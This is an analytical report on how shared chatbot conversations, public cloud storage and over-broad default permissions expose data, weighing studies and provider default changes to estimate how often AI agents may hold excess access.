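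Chatbot companies later had the same problem with a "share" button that copies a conversation to its own web address. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let ChatGPT users make shared conversations discoverable by search engines. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025), users had to turn the option on by picking a conversation to share and then ticking a box. Fast Company adds that users saw a warning not to share sensitive information.

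Despite these steps, almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations appeared on Google (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Some users presumably wanted an audience, but OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*). The option worked as described, so the main cause was that users misread it or ticked the box without much thought.

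xAI's chatbot Grok had no such box. Forbes (2025) reported that pressing "share" also made the conversation available to search engines, without a warning. By Google's own estimate, its index contained more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Fortune (2025) described medical and psychological questions among them, business details and at least one password. Users could hardly have misread a choice that xAI never offered them, so the main cause was the platform's decision to let search engines index every shared conversation.

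The two cases offer limited evidence on whether opt-in keeps more conversations out of search results than automatic publication does. ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, yet fewer of its conversations appeared in the index, as one would expect if the box kept most shared conversations out. The difference per shared link may be much larger than the difference in counts. But one count is a search engine's estimate, the other may come from a partial collection, and the comparison doesn't include either company's total number of shared links.

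Conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in search results in 2025 and again in July 2026. After the first case, Anthropic said it blocked search engines' crawlers and that users had posted the links themselves, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. In the second case, Reddit users found a search that brought up many shared conversations. TechSpot put the number in the hundreds. Nolan says some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses.

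Blocking Google's crawler may have contributed to shared Claude conversations appearing in search results. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to keep crawlers from opening certain pages, or add a "noindex" instruction to a page to keep it out of search results, but a crawler has to open the page to read that instruction. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both measures on Claude's shared conversations on 27 July 2026, so robots.txt was stopping Google from reading the noindex instruction. Google can still list the address of a page it hasn't opened if it has seen that address elsewhere. The article couldn't establish whether the noindex instruction was already there when the conversations first appeared in search results.

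Anthropic said the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". Long random addresses do rule out guessing. But people who press "share" often mean to show a conversation to one colleague, and TechSpot notes that Claude's message about "anyone with the link" didn't clearly mention search engines. The case seems to involve both search engines indexing the links and users misunderstanding what "share" meant.

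Journalists checked what happened next, but with only a few searches. Nolan found that the search described on Reddit no longer brought up conversations, although many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that searches still turned up Claude artifacts, which are documents and small apps that users make with the chatbot, including business plans, diagrams of computer infrastructure and plans for a clinical trial. Search Engine Journal notes that unsharing a conversation doesn't unpublish an artifact made in it. A user who unshares the conversation may well assume that the artifact is no longer public either.

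### Copies and trackers

Removing a page from search results doesn't remove copies of it. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found these chats on the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. Researchers also used the archive to find the share links for *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms.

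A conversation's address can also reach other companies without anyone posting it. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed the same question about pregnancy tests into each and recorded what the websites sent out. Fifteen of the chatbots sent the conversation's address or identifier to outside advertising, analytics or social media services. In most cases the address alone shouldn't be enough to read the conversation. LeakyLM, a 2026 study by the research institute IMDEA Networks, found that ChatGPT and Claude conversations opened only for their owner unless the owner shared them. Grok conversations opened by default for anyone with the address, and were always public if the user had no account. The study found no evidence that the tracking companies had read any conversations.

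A year after the Forbes report, only the secrecy of its address still protected a Grok conversation by default, and Grok's website was passing that address to other companies. A long address would be equally weak protection for an agent that requires no login if the address appeared in logs or analytics.

### Why these counts rarely give a rate

Estimating how often sharing goes wrong requires the total number of links people created, but the Box and chatbot cases only give counts of exposed items. The 100,000 indexed ChatGPT conversations would be 10% of all share links if users had created a million, but 0.1% if they had created 100 million. The counts show that hundreds of thousands of items can be exposed on one service, but they can't serve as a base rate for agents.

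Shared chatbot links can be used to estimate a rate for a later step, the share of exposed conversations that contain something private. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, collected shared ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that search engines had indexed and web archives had kept. They used pattern matching and a language model to analyse what users had typed in 100,342 of them, and found a privacy risk in 8,131, or 8%. Identifying details and locations were the most common private data. Financial, health and login data were much rarer, at 3% to 4% each.

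The 8% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests, because the automated method was only 77.5% accurate against expert judgements. If its error rate was the same across the whole collection, it misjudged 22.5% of conversations, more than it flagged, though the experts' sample may have contained unusually hard cases. The figure is close to Tenable's 9% for public buckets with sensitive data, but the two studies define sensitive data differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

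When disclosures happen within a conversation may matter more for agents. Long conversations carried a privacy risk 2.5 times as often as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. Someone who decides to share a conversation because of how it began may have forgotten what they typed near the end. An agent's record of a long task could cause the same problem, since it may contain data the agent read hours after the user last looked.

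### How a linked file reaches an assistant

A workplace assistant can expose a file shared with "anyone with the link" even if nobody guesses the address or finds it in a public search engine. Suppose a manager at the furniture shop puts everyone's pay in a spreadsheet, sets it to "anyone with the link" and pastes the link into a group chat. A support clerk joins the chat months later. The clerk could scroll back and open the file, but has no reason to. If the clerk asks an assistant what the managers earn, and the assistant can search the chat and follow links, it can find the spreadsheet and answer from it. On some services, clicking the link once can also add the file to those the clerk's account can search.

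Whether this happens depends on the product. An assistant that ignores links and reads only files shared with the clerk by name would miss the spreadsheet. Limiting the link to people in the company wouldn't help, because the clerk works there. Unlike outsiders, the company's administrators can count how many links of each type employees have created and how many of those lead to sensitive files.

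## Access that platforms grant unless someone removes it

Some platforms grant access by default, or with a feature the owner turned on for another reason, and that access lasts until somebody removes it. This differs from the public buckets and share links, which somebody had to open or create, even if they misunderstood the result. An agent can have too much access by default if it runs under an account or template that the platform set up in advance.

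### Power Apps portals

Microsoft Power Apps is a tool for building business apps with little programming, and a Power Apps portal is a public website connected to such an app. A portal displays records from the app's tables as lists. In 2021 a developer could also turn on a data feed for a list so that other programs could fetch its records. The tables had permissions that kept anonymous visitors out by default, but those permissions did not apply to a list unless the developer also turned on "Enable Table Permissions", a setting on a different tab that was off by default. A developer who turned on the feed and changed nothing else therefore let anyone on the internet read the list.

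*By Design* (2021), by the security company UpGuard, reports over a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. UpGuard notified 47 organisations whose portals exposed personal information, 38 million records in all. They included American Airlines, Maryland's health department and the haulage company J.B. Hunt, whose list had about 253,000 entries formatted like US Social Security numbers.

The owners' carelessness is a poor explanation for these exposures. Microsoft's own teams had left several portals open, including one with 332,000 records of people on the company's global payroll. Several government bodies told UpGuard they had reviewed their apps' security without noticing the problem, although Microsoft's documentation warned about it. Four portals had a medical appointments list with the same technical name, so UpGuard inferred that the list came from Microsoft's catalogue. If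 so, each customer who used it stored the same kind of sensitive data in the same place.

Microsoft first closed UpGuard's report, saying the behaviour was "by design". It later released a checking tool and turned table permissions on by default for new portals. A later review published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the 2021 feeds as a deprecated feature and says that owners must explicitly enable each interface that programs can use to reach a site's data. That requirement alone wouldn't have prevented the 2021 exposures, because those owners had also enabled theirs, without realising that the table permissions didn't apply to the feeds.

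The case doesn't provide a base rate. UpGuard found portals by guessing addresses and using search engines, and it doesn't say how many it checked. Microsoft didn't give a total either. Jercich reports in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* that a Microsoft representative said that only a small subset of customers had configured portals this way, and that the company's main design tool had strong privacy settings by default.

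Firebase and Supabase host databases that an app's code can query directly from a visitor's browser. The visitor can therefore also send queries that the app's developer never wrote, and only the database's access rules limit what comes back. Someone who builds such an app with an AI coding tool may not know that these rules exist.

### Permissions attached to programs

An agent's credentials most closely resemble the permissions of ordinary programs that run in the cloud. On Google Cloud, a virtual server runs under the project's "default service account" unless the customer chooses another identity. Google can automatically give that account the Editor role, which covers most of the project. Datadog found in September 2024 that 33% of Google Cloud servers had sensitive permissions through this account, down from 37% a year earlier. Of all servers, 13% had Editor access and another 20% could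 read all of the project's cloud storage. With these settings, a server that only resizes the furniture shop's product photographs could read every other file the project stores.

AWS servers get their permissions from a role that the customer has to attach, so the excessive data access found on 17.6% of them resulted more from customers' choices, though many customers may have chosen one of Amazon's ready-made policies. Excessive access to data was much more common than excessive control. Fewer than 1% of the servers had administrator privileges, 2.8% had permissions an attacker could use to gain them, and 4.3% had permissions that would let an attacker move to other servers.

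Datadog used different tests to get its figures of 33% for Google Cloud and 17.6% for AWS. On AWS it checked any role for access to storage, databases, stored passwords and copies of disks. On Google Cloud it checked only the default service account, so it missed servers to which customers had given too much access through accounts of their own. A wider test could only raise the Google figure, so the gap is probably real. Google's default may not explain all of it, though, because the two providers' customers may also differ in ways that affect it.

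Google's managed Kubernetes service runs many programs on shared groups of servers, called clusters. Datadog also found that the servers had a privileged service account in 15% of clusters. This was the default account in 6% of clusters and a customer-managed account in the other 9%. Removing the default would have fixed at most two-fifths of these cases, and perhaps fewer, because some customers would have replaced it with an equally broad account.

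Companies also give outside vendors access to their AWS accounts, for instance so that a vendor can collect logs. These integration roles resemble an agent's connectors, since an outside company's software uses them to read the customer's data. Datadog judged 10% of them dangerously overprivileged, meaning that the vendor could read all the data in the account or take the account over. The median organisation had three such roles and the average was 10.2. If each role had an independent 10% chance of being overprivileged, an organisation with three would have at least one with probability

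1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27

and an organisation with ten would have a 65% chance. As with buckets, clustering probably makes the true shares lower.

### Nine permissions where one would do

Datadog's tests show what a program can reach but not what it needs. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) estimated both for 789 serverless AWS applications whose code is public on GitHub. Serverless applications consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their tool reads an application's source code, lists every call to an AWS service, works out which permission each call requires, and compares those permissions with the ones the developer granted.

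The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The means are much further apart, at 683 granted and 2.4 needed. The paper's introduction gives means of 419 and 1.55, which are close to the same totals divided by the 1,293 functions instead of the 789 applications. Of the applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed.

The very high averages come almost entirely from wildcards, rules that allow every action matching a pattern. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their permissions had 2,878 permissions on average, against 15 for the other 605. They made up 23% of the sample but held 98% of all the permissions granted. The paper's headline finding, that developers could remove 99.65% of permissions, therefore mostly reflects wildcards. That percentage also depends on how many actions a wildcard covers, and the paper counts 106 actions in one place and 229 in another for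 the wildcard that allows everything in S3.

Wildcards explain less of how often applications have any excess. The share of applications with any excess was 59.2% with wildcards and 44.1% without. Sharing permissions between functions seems to be another cause. In 88.6% of the applications, the developer wrote one policy for all the functions, so each function had every permission that any of them needed. In one application, five functions worked with a single table of tasks. Each needed one permission and had six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

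Some of the excess permissions look like leftovers. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that it never called. In another, 517 of 570 permissions were for a tool that installs new versions of the software, and the running application didn't need them.

The program can mistake a needed permission for an excess one because it misses calls that go through some third-party libraries. It also adds back some permissions that look plausible, which can hide excess ones. As a check, the researchers ran functions from the case-study applications with the original and the reduced permissions. In a simulated copy of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same way under both, and the researchers traced only one failure to the reduction. The sample raises a larger doubt, because public code includes demonstrations and abandoned projects, whose developers have less reason to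 tighten permissions than a company with customer data.

The paper's breakdown of wildcards has the most useful numbers for a data-access forecast. A permission covers an action and the resource it applies to, and the 47.7% figure concerns only actions. In 354 applications, or 45%, at least one rule applied to every resource in the account. That isn't always a fault, since some actions don't apply to a particular resource. But 114 applications combined such a rule with a wildcard for all of a service's actions, and seven allowed every action on every resource. Together, these two groups make up 14% to 15% of the sample, depending on how far they overlap. This is close to Datadog's 17.6%, although not every service in the count stores data.

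### The origin of the 99.8% figure

The highest rate in the literature, the 99.8% that Parkinson and colleagues cite, is for GitHub workflows, which are automatic procedures that test or publish a project's code. Each run gets a temporary token for the project's repository. The rate comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), for which Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories.

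At the time, the token could read and write by default, and a developer could restrict it by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow file. Only 900 files, or 0.2%, had the field. The headline figure for over-privileged workflows is the other 99.8%. Koishybayev and colleagues didn't test whether any particular workflow needed to write. They argued that testing and publishing code seldom requires changing it, which is reasonable in general. But they found their repositories through a record of automated activity on GitHub, so the sample consisted largely of projects whose workflows act on GitHub, for example by updating the repository. Some of these must have needed write access.

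The timing also pushed the figure up. GitHub (2021) announced the permissions field in April 2021, and the researchers chose repositories based on activity up to July 2021. Most developers had had about three months to learn about the field and edit files that already worked. In the same announcement, GitHub introduced a setting that let administrators make tokens read-only for a whole repository or organisation. That setting doesn't appear in the workflow file, so the researchers would have counted a workflow restricted this way as having write access.

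So the 99.8% is the share of workflow files in which nobody had used a new option. It is good evidence that people leave a default alone when nothing forces them to look at it, though it is a poor measure of how many workflows had access they didn't need.

Later studies can't just repeat the count, because the default has changed. In February 2023 GitHub made the token read-only by default for new organisations and left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). A workflow file without the field may now give the token read-only or write access, depending on the organisation's age and settings. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 27,863 workflow files from established Java, Python and C++ projects and still found widespread gaps between recommended practice on permissions and what developers wrote.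 These gaps don't show how many workflows have more access than they need.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) comes closer to measuring what access is needed. Its current version uses workflows collected in October 2026 from the most popular GitHub repositories. Each workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps that share one token. The researchers looked up which permissions each step requires and called a job over-privileged if any step could use a permission that only another step needed. By this test, 46.3% of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged.

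Most of the rest couldn't have failed the test, because they had only one step or the researchers' reference list didn't cover enough of their steps. Of the 6,175 jobs with at least two steps that the list covered, 5,986 (97%) failed. A failure rate that high is almost inevitable when several steps with different tasks share a token.

Moazen and colleagues then ran some of the jobs that had failed and recorded which permissions each step used. Of the 39 that ran successfully, 38 were over-privileged. That number fell to 14, or 36%, when the researchers ignored three permissions that only let a step read what anyone can read in a public repository. The 36% isn't a rate for GitHub as a whole, because all 39 jobs came from the group that had failed. Applying it to the 46.3% of jobs in that group would give about 17% of all jobs, but this is only a rough guide because the researchers picked the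 jobs they ran for variety.

The drop from 38 to 14 came entirely from changing the definition to exclude access that gave nobody anything new. The jobs, steps and recorded behaviour were the same. In a private repository, the same three permissions could expose confidential code, so leaving them out would be a mistake.

### Keys that exist before anyone asks for them

Companies that build agents often rent the language model from a cloud provider. A program can prove its identity to the model service with short-lived credentials, which the cloud platform issues and replaces automatically, or with a long-lived key, which works for anyone who copies it. Datadog's November 2026 survey found that the use of these two methods differed widely across the three main clouds.

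| Service | Default or option | Organisations | What Datadog counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Foundry | Long-lived keys already generated | 97% | Kept the default, so keys are available |
| Google's Gemini | Long-lived keys on offer | Nearly half | Use the keys |
| Amazon Bedrock | Long-lived keys on offer | 17% | Use the keys |

The last column shows that the Microsoft and Amazon figures measure different things, so comparing them is not a natural experiment on defaults. Microsoft creates the keys in advance, and 97% of Azure organisations have them. An organisation counts towards that 97% if it never turned the keys off, even if all its programs use short-lived credentials. The Amazon figure is the share of customers who use a key, which is 17%. The equivalent share for Azure could be 90% or 20%.

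Gemini and Bedrock make a fairer comparison, because Datadog counted use on both. Their rates differ almost threefold, and Datadog doesn't report that either service creates keys in advance, so something other than pre-made keys must matter a lot. Google's instructions may lead more developers to use a key, or Gemini may attract more small teams that want to start quickly.

Habits unrelated to AI may also explain part of the contrast. The same survey covers how organisations let GitHub workflows sign in to their cloud accounts. On Azure, 95% used long-lived credentials for at least some of these sign-ins, compared with 78% on Google Cloud and 46% on AWS, which is the same order as in the table. If Azure's customers rely on long-lived credentials more in general, many would probably use keys for AI services even if Microsoft didn't create them in advance.

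The 97% supports only the narrower claim that very few organisations remove a credential that the platform has already created. To learn whether the default increases use, Datadog would have to count the Azure organisations whose programs sign in with keys, preferably before and after a change in the default. The keys are also only indirect evidence about access to data. Someone who steals one can use the model at the owner's expense, and Datadog describes criminals who resell such access, but the thief can't necessarily read the company's files.

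### Unused access and harmful access

The published rates of excess access run from 10% to nearly 100%, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| GitHub workflow files with no permissions field, 2021 | 99.8% |
| GitHub jobs with several known steps in which a step can use another step's permission, 2026 | 97% |
| Serverless applications with at least one unneeded action | 47.7% |
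| Google Cloud servers with Editor access or access to all storage through the default account, 2024 | 33% |
| AWS servers with access to all the data of some kind, 2024 | 17.6% |
| Serverless applications with every action of some service on every resource | 14–15% |
| Vendor roles that can read all the account's data or take it over, 2024 | 10% |

The top rows measure access that someone granted although the program doesn't need it, or that nobody restricted. Much of it reveals no additional data. The function that listed tasks had five unnecessary permissions, but they all applied to a table it already had to read. They are a security problem because an attacker who took over the function could delete the tasks, but they don't expose more data. The finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions also belongs with these rows. A permission can go unused for months and still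 be necessary, such as one for restoring a backup after a failure.

A forecast of over-permissioned agents should start from the stricter measures, which range from 10% to 33%. They measure whether a program can reach a large amount of data, which is much closer to the event being forecast, an agent whose credentials reach something outside its written purpose. The 17.6% for AWS servers is the best single figure because Datadog checked every role, not just the default one. The 99.8% figure is a poor starting point because it shows little more than that a careful reviewer can find one unneeded permission almost anywhere.

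The stricter measures have errors in both directions. Datadog didn't check need, so its 17.6% includes programs such as backup tools that have to read everything, but it leaves out programs with only a little access they shouldn't have. A policy that named the parcel table and the payroll table would pass Datadog's test, although it would give the furniture agent access outside its purpose. The second error is probably larger, because there are many more ways to have one table too many than to have all of them. The rate for ordinary programs under the written-purpose test is therefore likely to be above 17.6%. It could be well above, since 45% of serverless applications have a rule that covers every resource.

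Evidence that such access leads to actual harm is thin. A Google Cloud report covered by Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025) found that 46% of observed security alerts involved an overprivileged service account. To interpret this, one needs to know how common such accounts are where there is no alert. If a third of accounts were overprivileged anyway, in line with Datadog's figure for Google Cloud servers, the odds of finding one behind an alert would be about 1.7 times the ordinary odds:

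(0.46 / 0.54) ÷ (0.33 / 0.67) ≈ 1.7

That would be a moderate association, and it could arise partly because monitoring software flags broad permissions themselves. The comparison also mixes accounts with servers.

Unused access may matter more for an agent than for these programs. An ordinary program's code determines which permissions it uses, so the rest go unused unless there is a bug or an attack. An agent chooses its actions as it works, and may use a permission that nobody expected it to need.

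## What changed when providers closed access by default

Since 2018, cloud providers have several times changed default settings to better protect new storage or servers, with very different results. Microsoft began blocking public access on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023, and the share of Azure containers open to the public fell by about half in a year and halved again the year after. Amazon had made a similar change to S3 seven months earlier, but the share of S3 buckets open to the public stayed almost the same.

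Each change is a natural experiment. The provider altered the setting for some items and not others on a known date, so a researcher can compare the two groups, or compare exposure before and after. But nobody assigned customers at random, and over the same years customers were also reading about leaks, buying monitoring software and retiring old systems. Any of these could have reduced exposure even without a new default.

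### Azure's storage accounts

Azure groups containers into storage accounts. New containers were already private before the change, but an owner could make one public by changing its setting. Each account also had a switch that blocked public access to all its containers, but it was off by default on new accounts. Datadog noted in 2023 that Microsoft planned to turn it on by default for new accounts that November. Since then, anyone who wants a public container in a new account has had to turn off the switch before changing the container's setting. Older accounts kept their existing settings.

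Datadog published its 2023 survey that same November, so its finding that 5% of Azure containers were public dates from just before the change. By September 2024, Datadog found that 2.6% of containers were public and 42% were in accounts that blocked public access. In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs (2025) reported that 1.3% were public and 58% were in accounts that blocked public access.

This is the best before-and-after series for any of the storage defaults, because the same company measured exposure before and after the change. But only one of its measurements predates the change, so we can't tell whether the public share was already falling. If it had been halving every year, the new default would explain little of the later decline.

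General improvement in security probably explains some of the fall. The share of AWS virtual servers with sensitive permissions also fell, from 23% in Datadog (2023) to a little over 18% a year later, a drop of about a fifth. Customers attach those permissions themselves, so no platform default sets them. Azure's public share fell by 48% over the same year. If customers had become more careful about public containers at the same rate as they did about server permissions, Azure's share would have fallen from 5% to about 4%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop.

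Growth in the number of containers could also have lowered the percentage. If customers closed no public containers and made every new one private, the total would have had to grow by 92% in about a year to bring 5% down to 2.6%, then double again by 2025. Growth that fast among existing customers seems unlikely, even though Azure use is growing and some programs create private containers by the thousand. Datadog's customer base also changes from year to year, and a few large new customers with a low share of public containers could lower the percentage.

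### Amazon's block and the buckets it missed

Amazon's public access block, an option since November 2018, became the default in April 2023, but only for new buckets. As in Azure, these were already private, so the change added a second barrier to making one public.

Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the share of S3 buckets with a full block rose from 73% to 79%, while the public share stayed at about 1.5%. All the public buckets were among the uncovered ones, and the rate in that group went up:

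1.5 / 27 ≈ 5.6% in 2023

1.48 / 21 ≈ 7.0% in 2024

Rounding in the published figures can't explain the rise. If the uncovered group had lost the same proportion of its public and private buckets, 5.6% of those remaining would still have been public, and the overall public share would have fallen to about 1.2%. Nearly all the buckets that left the group must have been private.

This is what we would expect from how people use the block. Someone who creates a bucket for backups and never touches the permissions gets a private bucket with or without it. Someone who wants to publish product photographs turns the block off. The block makes a difference only for an owner who would have opened a bucket by mistake and stops when AWS refuses the change. Such owners may be a small minority of those who create buckets in any year, even if they cause many of the leaks.

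The same calculation gives a different result for Azure.

| | S3, 2023 | S3, 2024 | Azure, 2024 | Azure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered by a block | 27% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Public, as a share of all | 1.5% | 1.48% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Public, as a share of those not covered | 5.6% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 3.1% |

In Azure, the uncovered group shrank and the public share within it fell too. If only the size of the group had changed, the overall public share would have fallen from 2.6% to 1.9%, a little over half of the actual fall. The rest can't be a direct effect of the block, because the containers still in the uncovered group didn't have one. Owners may have closed public containers in old accounts, turned the block on in the accounts that needed it most, or added many private containers to old accounts, which the new default doesn't cover.

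The two providers may differ because Amazon's customers had already been able to use an optional block for more than four years and had seen a lot of bad publicity. By 2023, they may have fixed many of the accidental openings, leaving mostly buckets that somebody wanted open. Azure started from 5%, so more of its public containers may have been mistakes. This is a guess, since neither provider's settings record why a container is public.

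The survey results are too weak to show that Amazon's default had no effect. Datadog's 2023 survey took place after the April change, so it can't serve as a baseline. The 2022 survey came before the change but used a broader definition of a public bucket. The public share might also have risen without the default, as less experienced customers moved to the cloud. As Laminar explains, the default also blocks public access to single files in private buckets, which Datadog doesn't count.

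Comparing buckets created in March 2023 with those created in May 2023 would avoid most of these problems, because the default would differ but the owners, the product and the publicity would be nearly the same. Datadog has published a comparison by age for servers but not for buckets.

Coverage may have grown faster before 2023 than after. In notes on Datadog's 2024 edition, Helton says its graph shows a nearly 30% increase over two years in buckets with a block. Coverage in 2022 was about 49% if that means 30 percentage points, or about 61% if it means 30% of the starting value. Either way, it rose by at least 12 points in the year that included the new default, compared with 6 points the following year. The levelling off that Tafani-Dereeper reported in 2025 fits this slowdown.

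### The claim of a fall from 16 million to under 2,000

Digital Shadows, a security company, published the numbers behind the often-repeated claim that the optional block of 2018 cut S3 exposure from 16 million to under 2,000. Its May 2019 report, now on the website of the security company ReliaQuest, described a spike of just over 16 million exposed files shortly before Amazon introduced the block. The report's latest count, from 16 May 2019, was 1,895 open buckets. The two counts aren't comparable, because one bucket can hold many files.

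The two figures use different units, files and buckets. If the 1,895 buckets held 16 million files in total, they would average only about 8,400 files each. The 1,951 public buckets that Rapid7 found in 2013 listed an average of about 65 million files each. The two figures are therefore compatible with a large fall in exposure, no change, or a rise.

The same report finds that the number of exposed S3 files rose by 79.7 million over the year. Its chart must count something different, because the latest value is barely visible next to the spike of 16 million. The chart might show files detected in a given week, for example, and the annual figure files detected altogether, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

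Even with matching units, the peak of a spike is a poor baseline. One company could have caused the spike by opening a single bucket with 16 million files, and ended it by closing the bucket a week later. In November 2018, the block also had no effect until a customer turned it on, so a near-total disappearance within six months would have required almost every careless owner to adopt a new security feature in that time.

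Later scans make such a disappearance very unlikely. The results in *Stratosphere* imply that Cable and colleagues found about 109,000 public Amazon buckets in work that began in late 2019, nearly 60 times the 1,895 that Digital Shadows counted. The teams searched in different ways, so the gap doesn't measure growth, but it does mean that the Digital Shadows count can't have been close to the total number of open buckets.

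Digital Shadows also counted exposed files on other systems, which gives a rough comparison. Files exposed through FTP, an old method of transferring files, increased by more than 54 million in the same year. Exposure rose both on FTP servers, which Amazon's block didn't cover, and on Amazon's storage. We can't tell where it grew faster without knowing how many files each system held to begin with.

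### Dangerous permissions kept rising until 2020

Cable and colleagues also studied how permissions changed over time, which gives better evidence about the optional features of 2018. They took the public buckets whose access control lists strangers could read, and called a bucket vulnerable if strangers could add files, delete files or change its permissions. They then sorted the buckets by the year they were created or last updated.

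The vulnerable share on AWS dipped for 2017 and 2018. The dip coincided with the launch of Macie, an Amazon service that looks for sensitive data in public buckets, and with a series of Amazon blog posts about S3 security. The share was rising again within a year and was higher in 2020, even though Amazon had released the block and other security features in late 2018. Buckets from the most recent year were 1.6 times as likely to be vulnerable as those from five years earlier, and 4 times as likely as those from ten years earlier. Google's buckets showed no such trend.

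Part of this rise could come from the method. All the data are from one round of scanning, so the old buckets in it are those that survived. An owner with a dangerous bucket from 2010 had ten years to notice and fix it, or to delete it. Suppose that owners made mistakes at the same rate every year, and that each year they fixed or deleted 13% of the vulnerable buckets but none of the others. After ten years, about a quarter of the vulnerable ones would be left:

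0.87^10 ≈ 0.25

New buckets would then be four times as likely to be vulnerable as ten-year-old ones, even if no one's habits had changed. Under the same assumption, the difference after five years would be twofold, not far from the 1.6-fold difference that Cable and colleagues observed.

Google's flat trend is the main argument against this explanation. Owners of old Google buckets had just as long to fix their mistakes, so the same effect alone should have produced a trend there too, unless Google's customers rarely fix anything. Cable and colleagues suggest that Amazon's permissions had become more complicated. When they wrote, S3 had more than 100 actions, compared with 14 on Google's service. They also mention that cloud services had become easier for beginners.

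The dates may also be biased because strangers sometimes add files to buckets that anyone can write to. Each new file makes the bucket look recently updated, so some old vulnerable buckets would be counted in recent years. Cable and colleagues found files left by scanning campaigns in about 3% of public buckets, nearly all on AWS.

The vulnerable share is a share of public buckets only. The block may have removed many harmless buckets from that group while leaving the dangerous ones open, in which case the share would rise even if the number of vulnerable buckets fell. But if the 2018 features had sharply reduced dangerous permissions across S3, the trend would probably have at least paused afterwards, and the pause came before them. More likely, the owners who turned on the optional block weren't the ones who needed it most.

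### New servers and old servers

Virtual servers provide the clearest evidence that a default reaches new items before existing ones. A program on an AWS server gets its credentials from a local service called the Instance Metadata Service. In version 1, any simple request from the server returned them. An attacker who could trick a web application into fetching an address they chose could therefore obtain the server's credentials and read whatever the server could read. According to Datadog, attackers used this technique in several well-known breaches, including the one at the bank Capital One. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* cites critical reports of related flaws at the US Department of Defense and the search company DuckDuckGo.

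Amazon released version 2 of its Instance Metadata Service (IMDSv2) in 2019. Version 2 requires a program to open a session before it can request credentials, which a tricked web application usually can't do. But servers still accepted version 1 unless their owners enforced version 2. Three years after the release, only 7% of servers enforced it.

Amazon then changed the defaults in steps. In late 2022 it let the makers of machine images, the templates for new servers, require version 2. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* says that all servers started from Amazon Linux 2023 accept only version 2, and that the operating system makes no version 1 requests itself, so the stricter setting doesn't break it. In November 2023 Amazon announced safer defaults for servers started from its web console. In March 2024 it added a setting that makes version 2 the default for all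 of an account's new servers, but customers have to turn it on separately for each region (AWS, 2024).

Enforcement rose to 21% of servers in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025. Defaults and awareness spread at the same time, so the rising total doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing servers by age is more informative. In September 2024, Datadog found enforcement on 42% of running servers that customers had started in the previous two weeks, but on only 10% of those more than a year old.

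Awareness was probably not the main cause, because it should have led owners to tighten old servers too. Tightening a server takes one command. In Datadog's logs, 70% of servers had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks. Only 32% enforced it, so the owners of roughly 38% of all servers could have turned version 1 off without breaking anything. Some of those owners may have worried that a program that runs once a month still needed version 1, but most had probably never checked.

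The gap between 42% and 10% somewhat overstates the effect of defaults, because part of it comes from differences between the servers' owners. Teams that replace their servers every week tend to use automated templates and modern images, and they may pay more attention to security in general. Their servers dominate the group under two weeks old, while neglected systems dominate the group over a year old. Datadog found that organisations varied widely, with 23% enforcing version 2 on every server and 22% on none.

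The 42% also shows the limits of a partial default. More than half of the newest servers still accepted version 1 because their owners used an older image, started them by a route the new defaults didn't cover, or hadn't turned on the account setting. Microsoft and Google enforce similar protections on their own clouds by default.

Owners do sometimes turn on a protection that is off by default. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service doesn't record audit logs, which show who did what, unless the customer turns them on. Datadog reports that nearly three-quarters of clusters have these logs, which it describes as low adoption. That is still ten times the share of servers that enforced version 2 after three years. Datadog's customers pay for a product that reads logs, so they have an immediate reason to want them, whereas enforcing version 2 brings no visible benefit until it stops an attack.

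### How quickly a default for new items works

A short calculation shows why the same kind of change can look powerful in one place and useless in another. Let s be the share of items that are open at the start, n the share among new items under the new default, and r the share of items that owners replace each year. If the total number of items stays the same, the open share after t years is

n + (s − n) × (1 − r)^t

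Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 agents, of which 50 (5%) are open to strangers. The platform changes its default so that only 1% of new agents are open, but doesn't change the existing ones. The table gives the number of open agents at two replacement rates.

| Years after the change | 10% replaced each year | 60% replaced each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 46 | 26 |
| 2 | 42 | 16 |
| 3 | 39 | 13 |
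| 5 | 34 | 10 |

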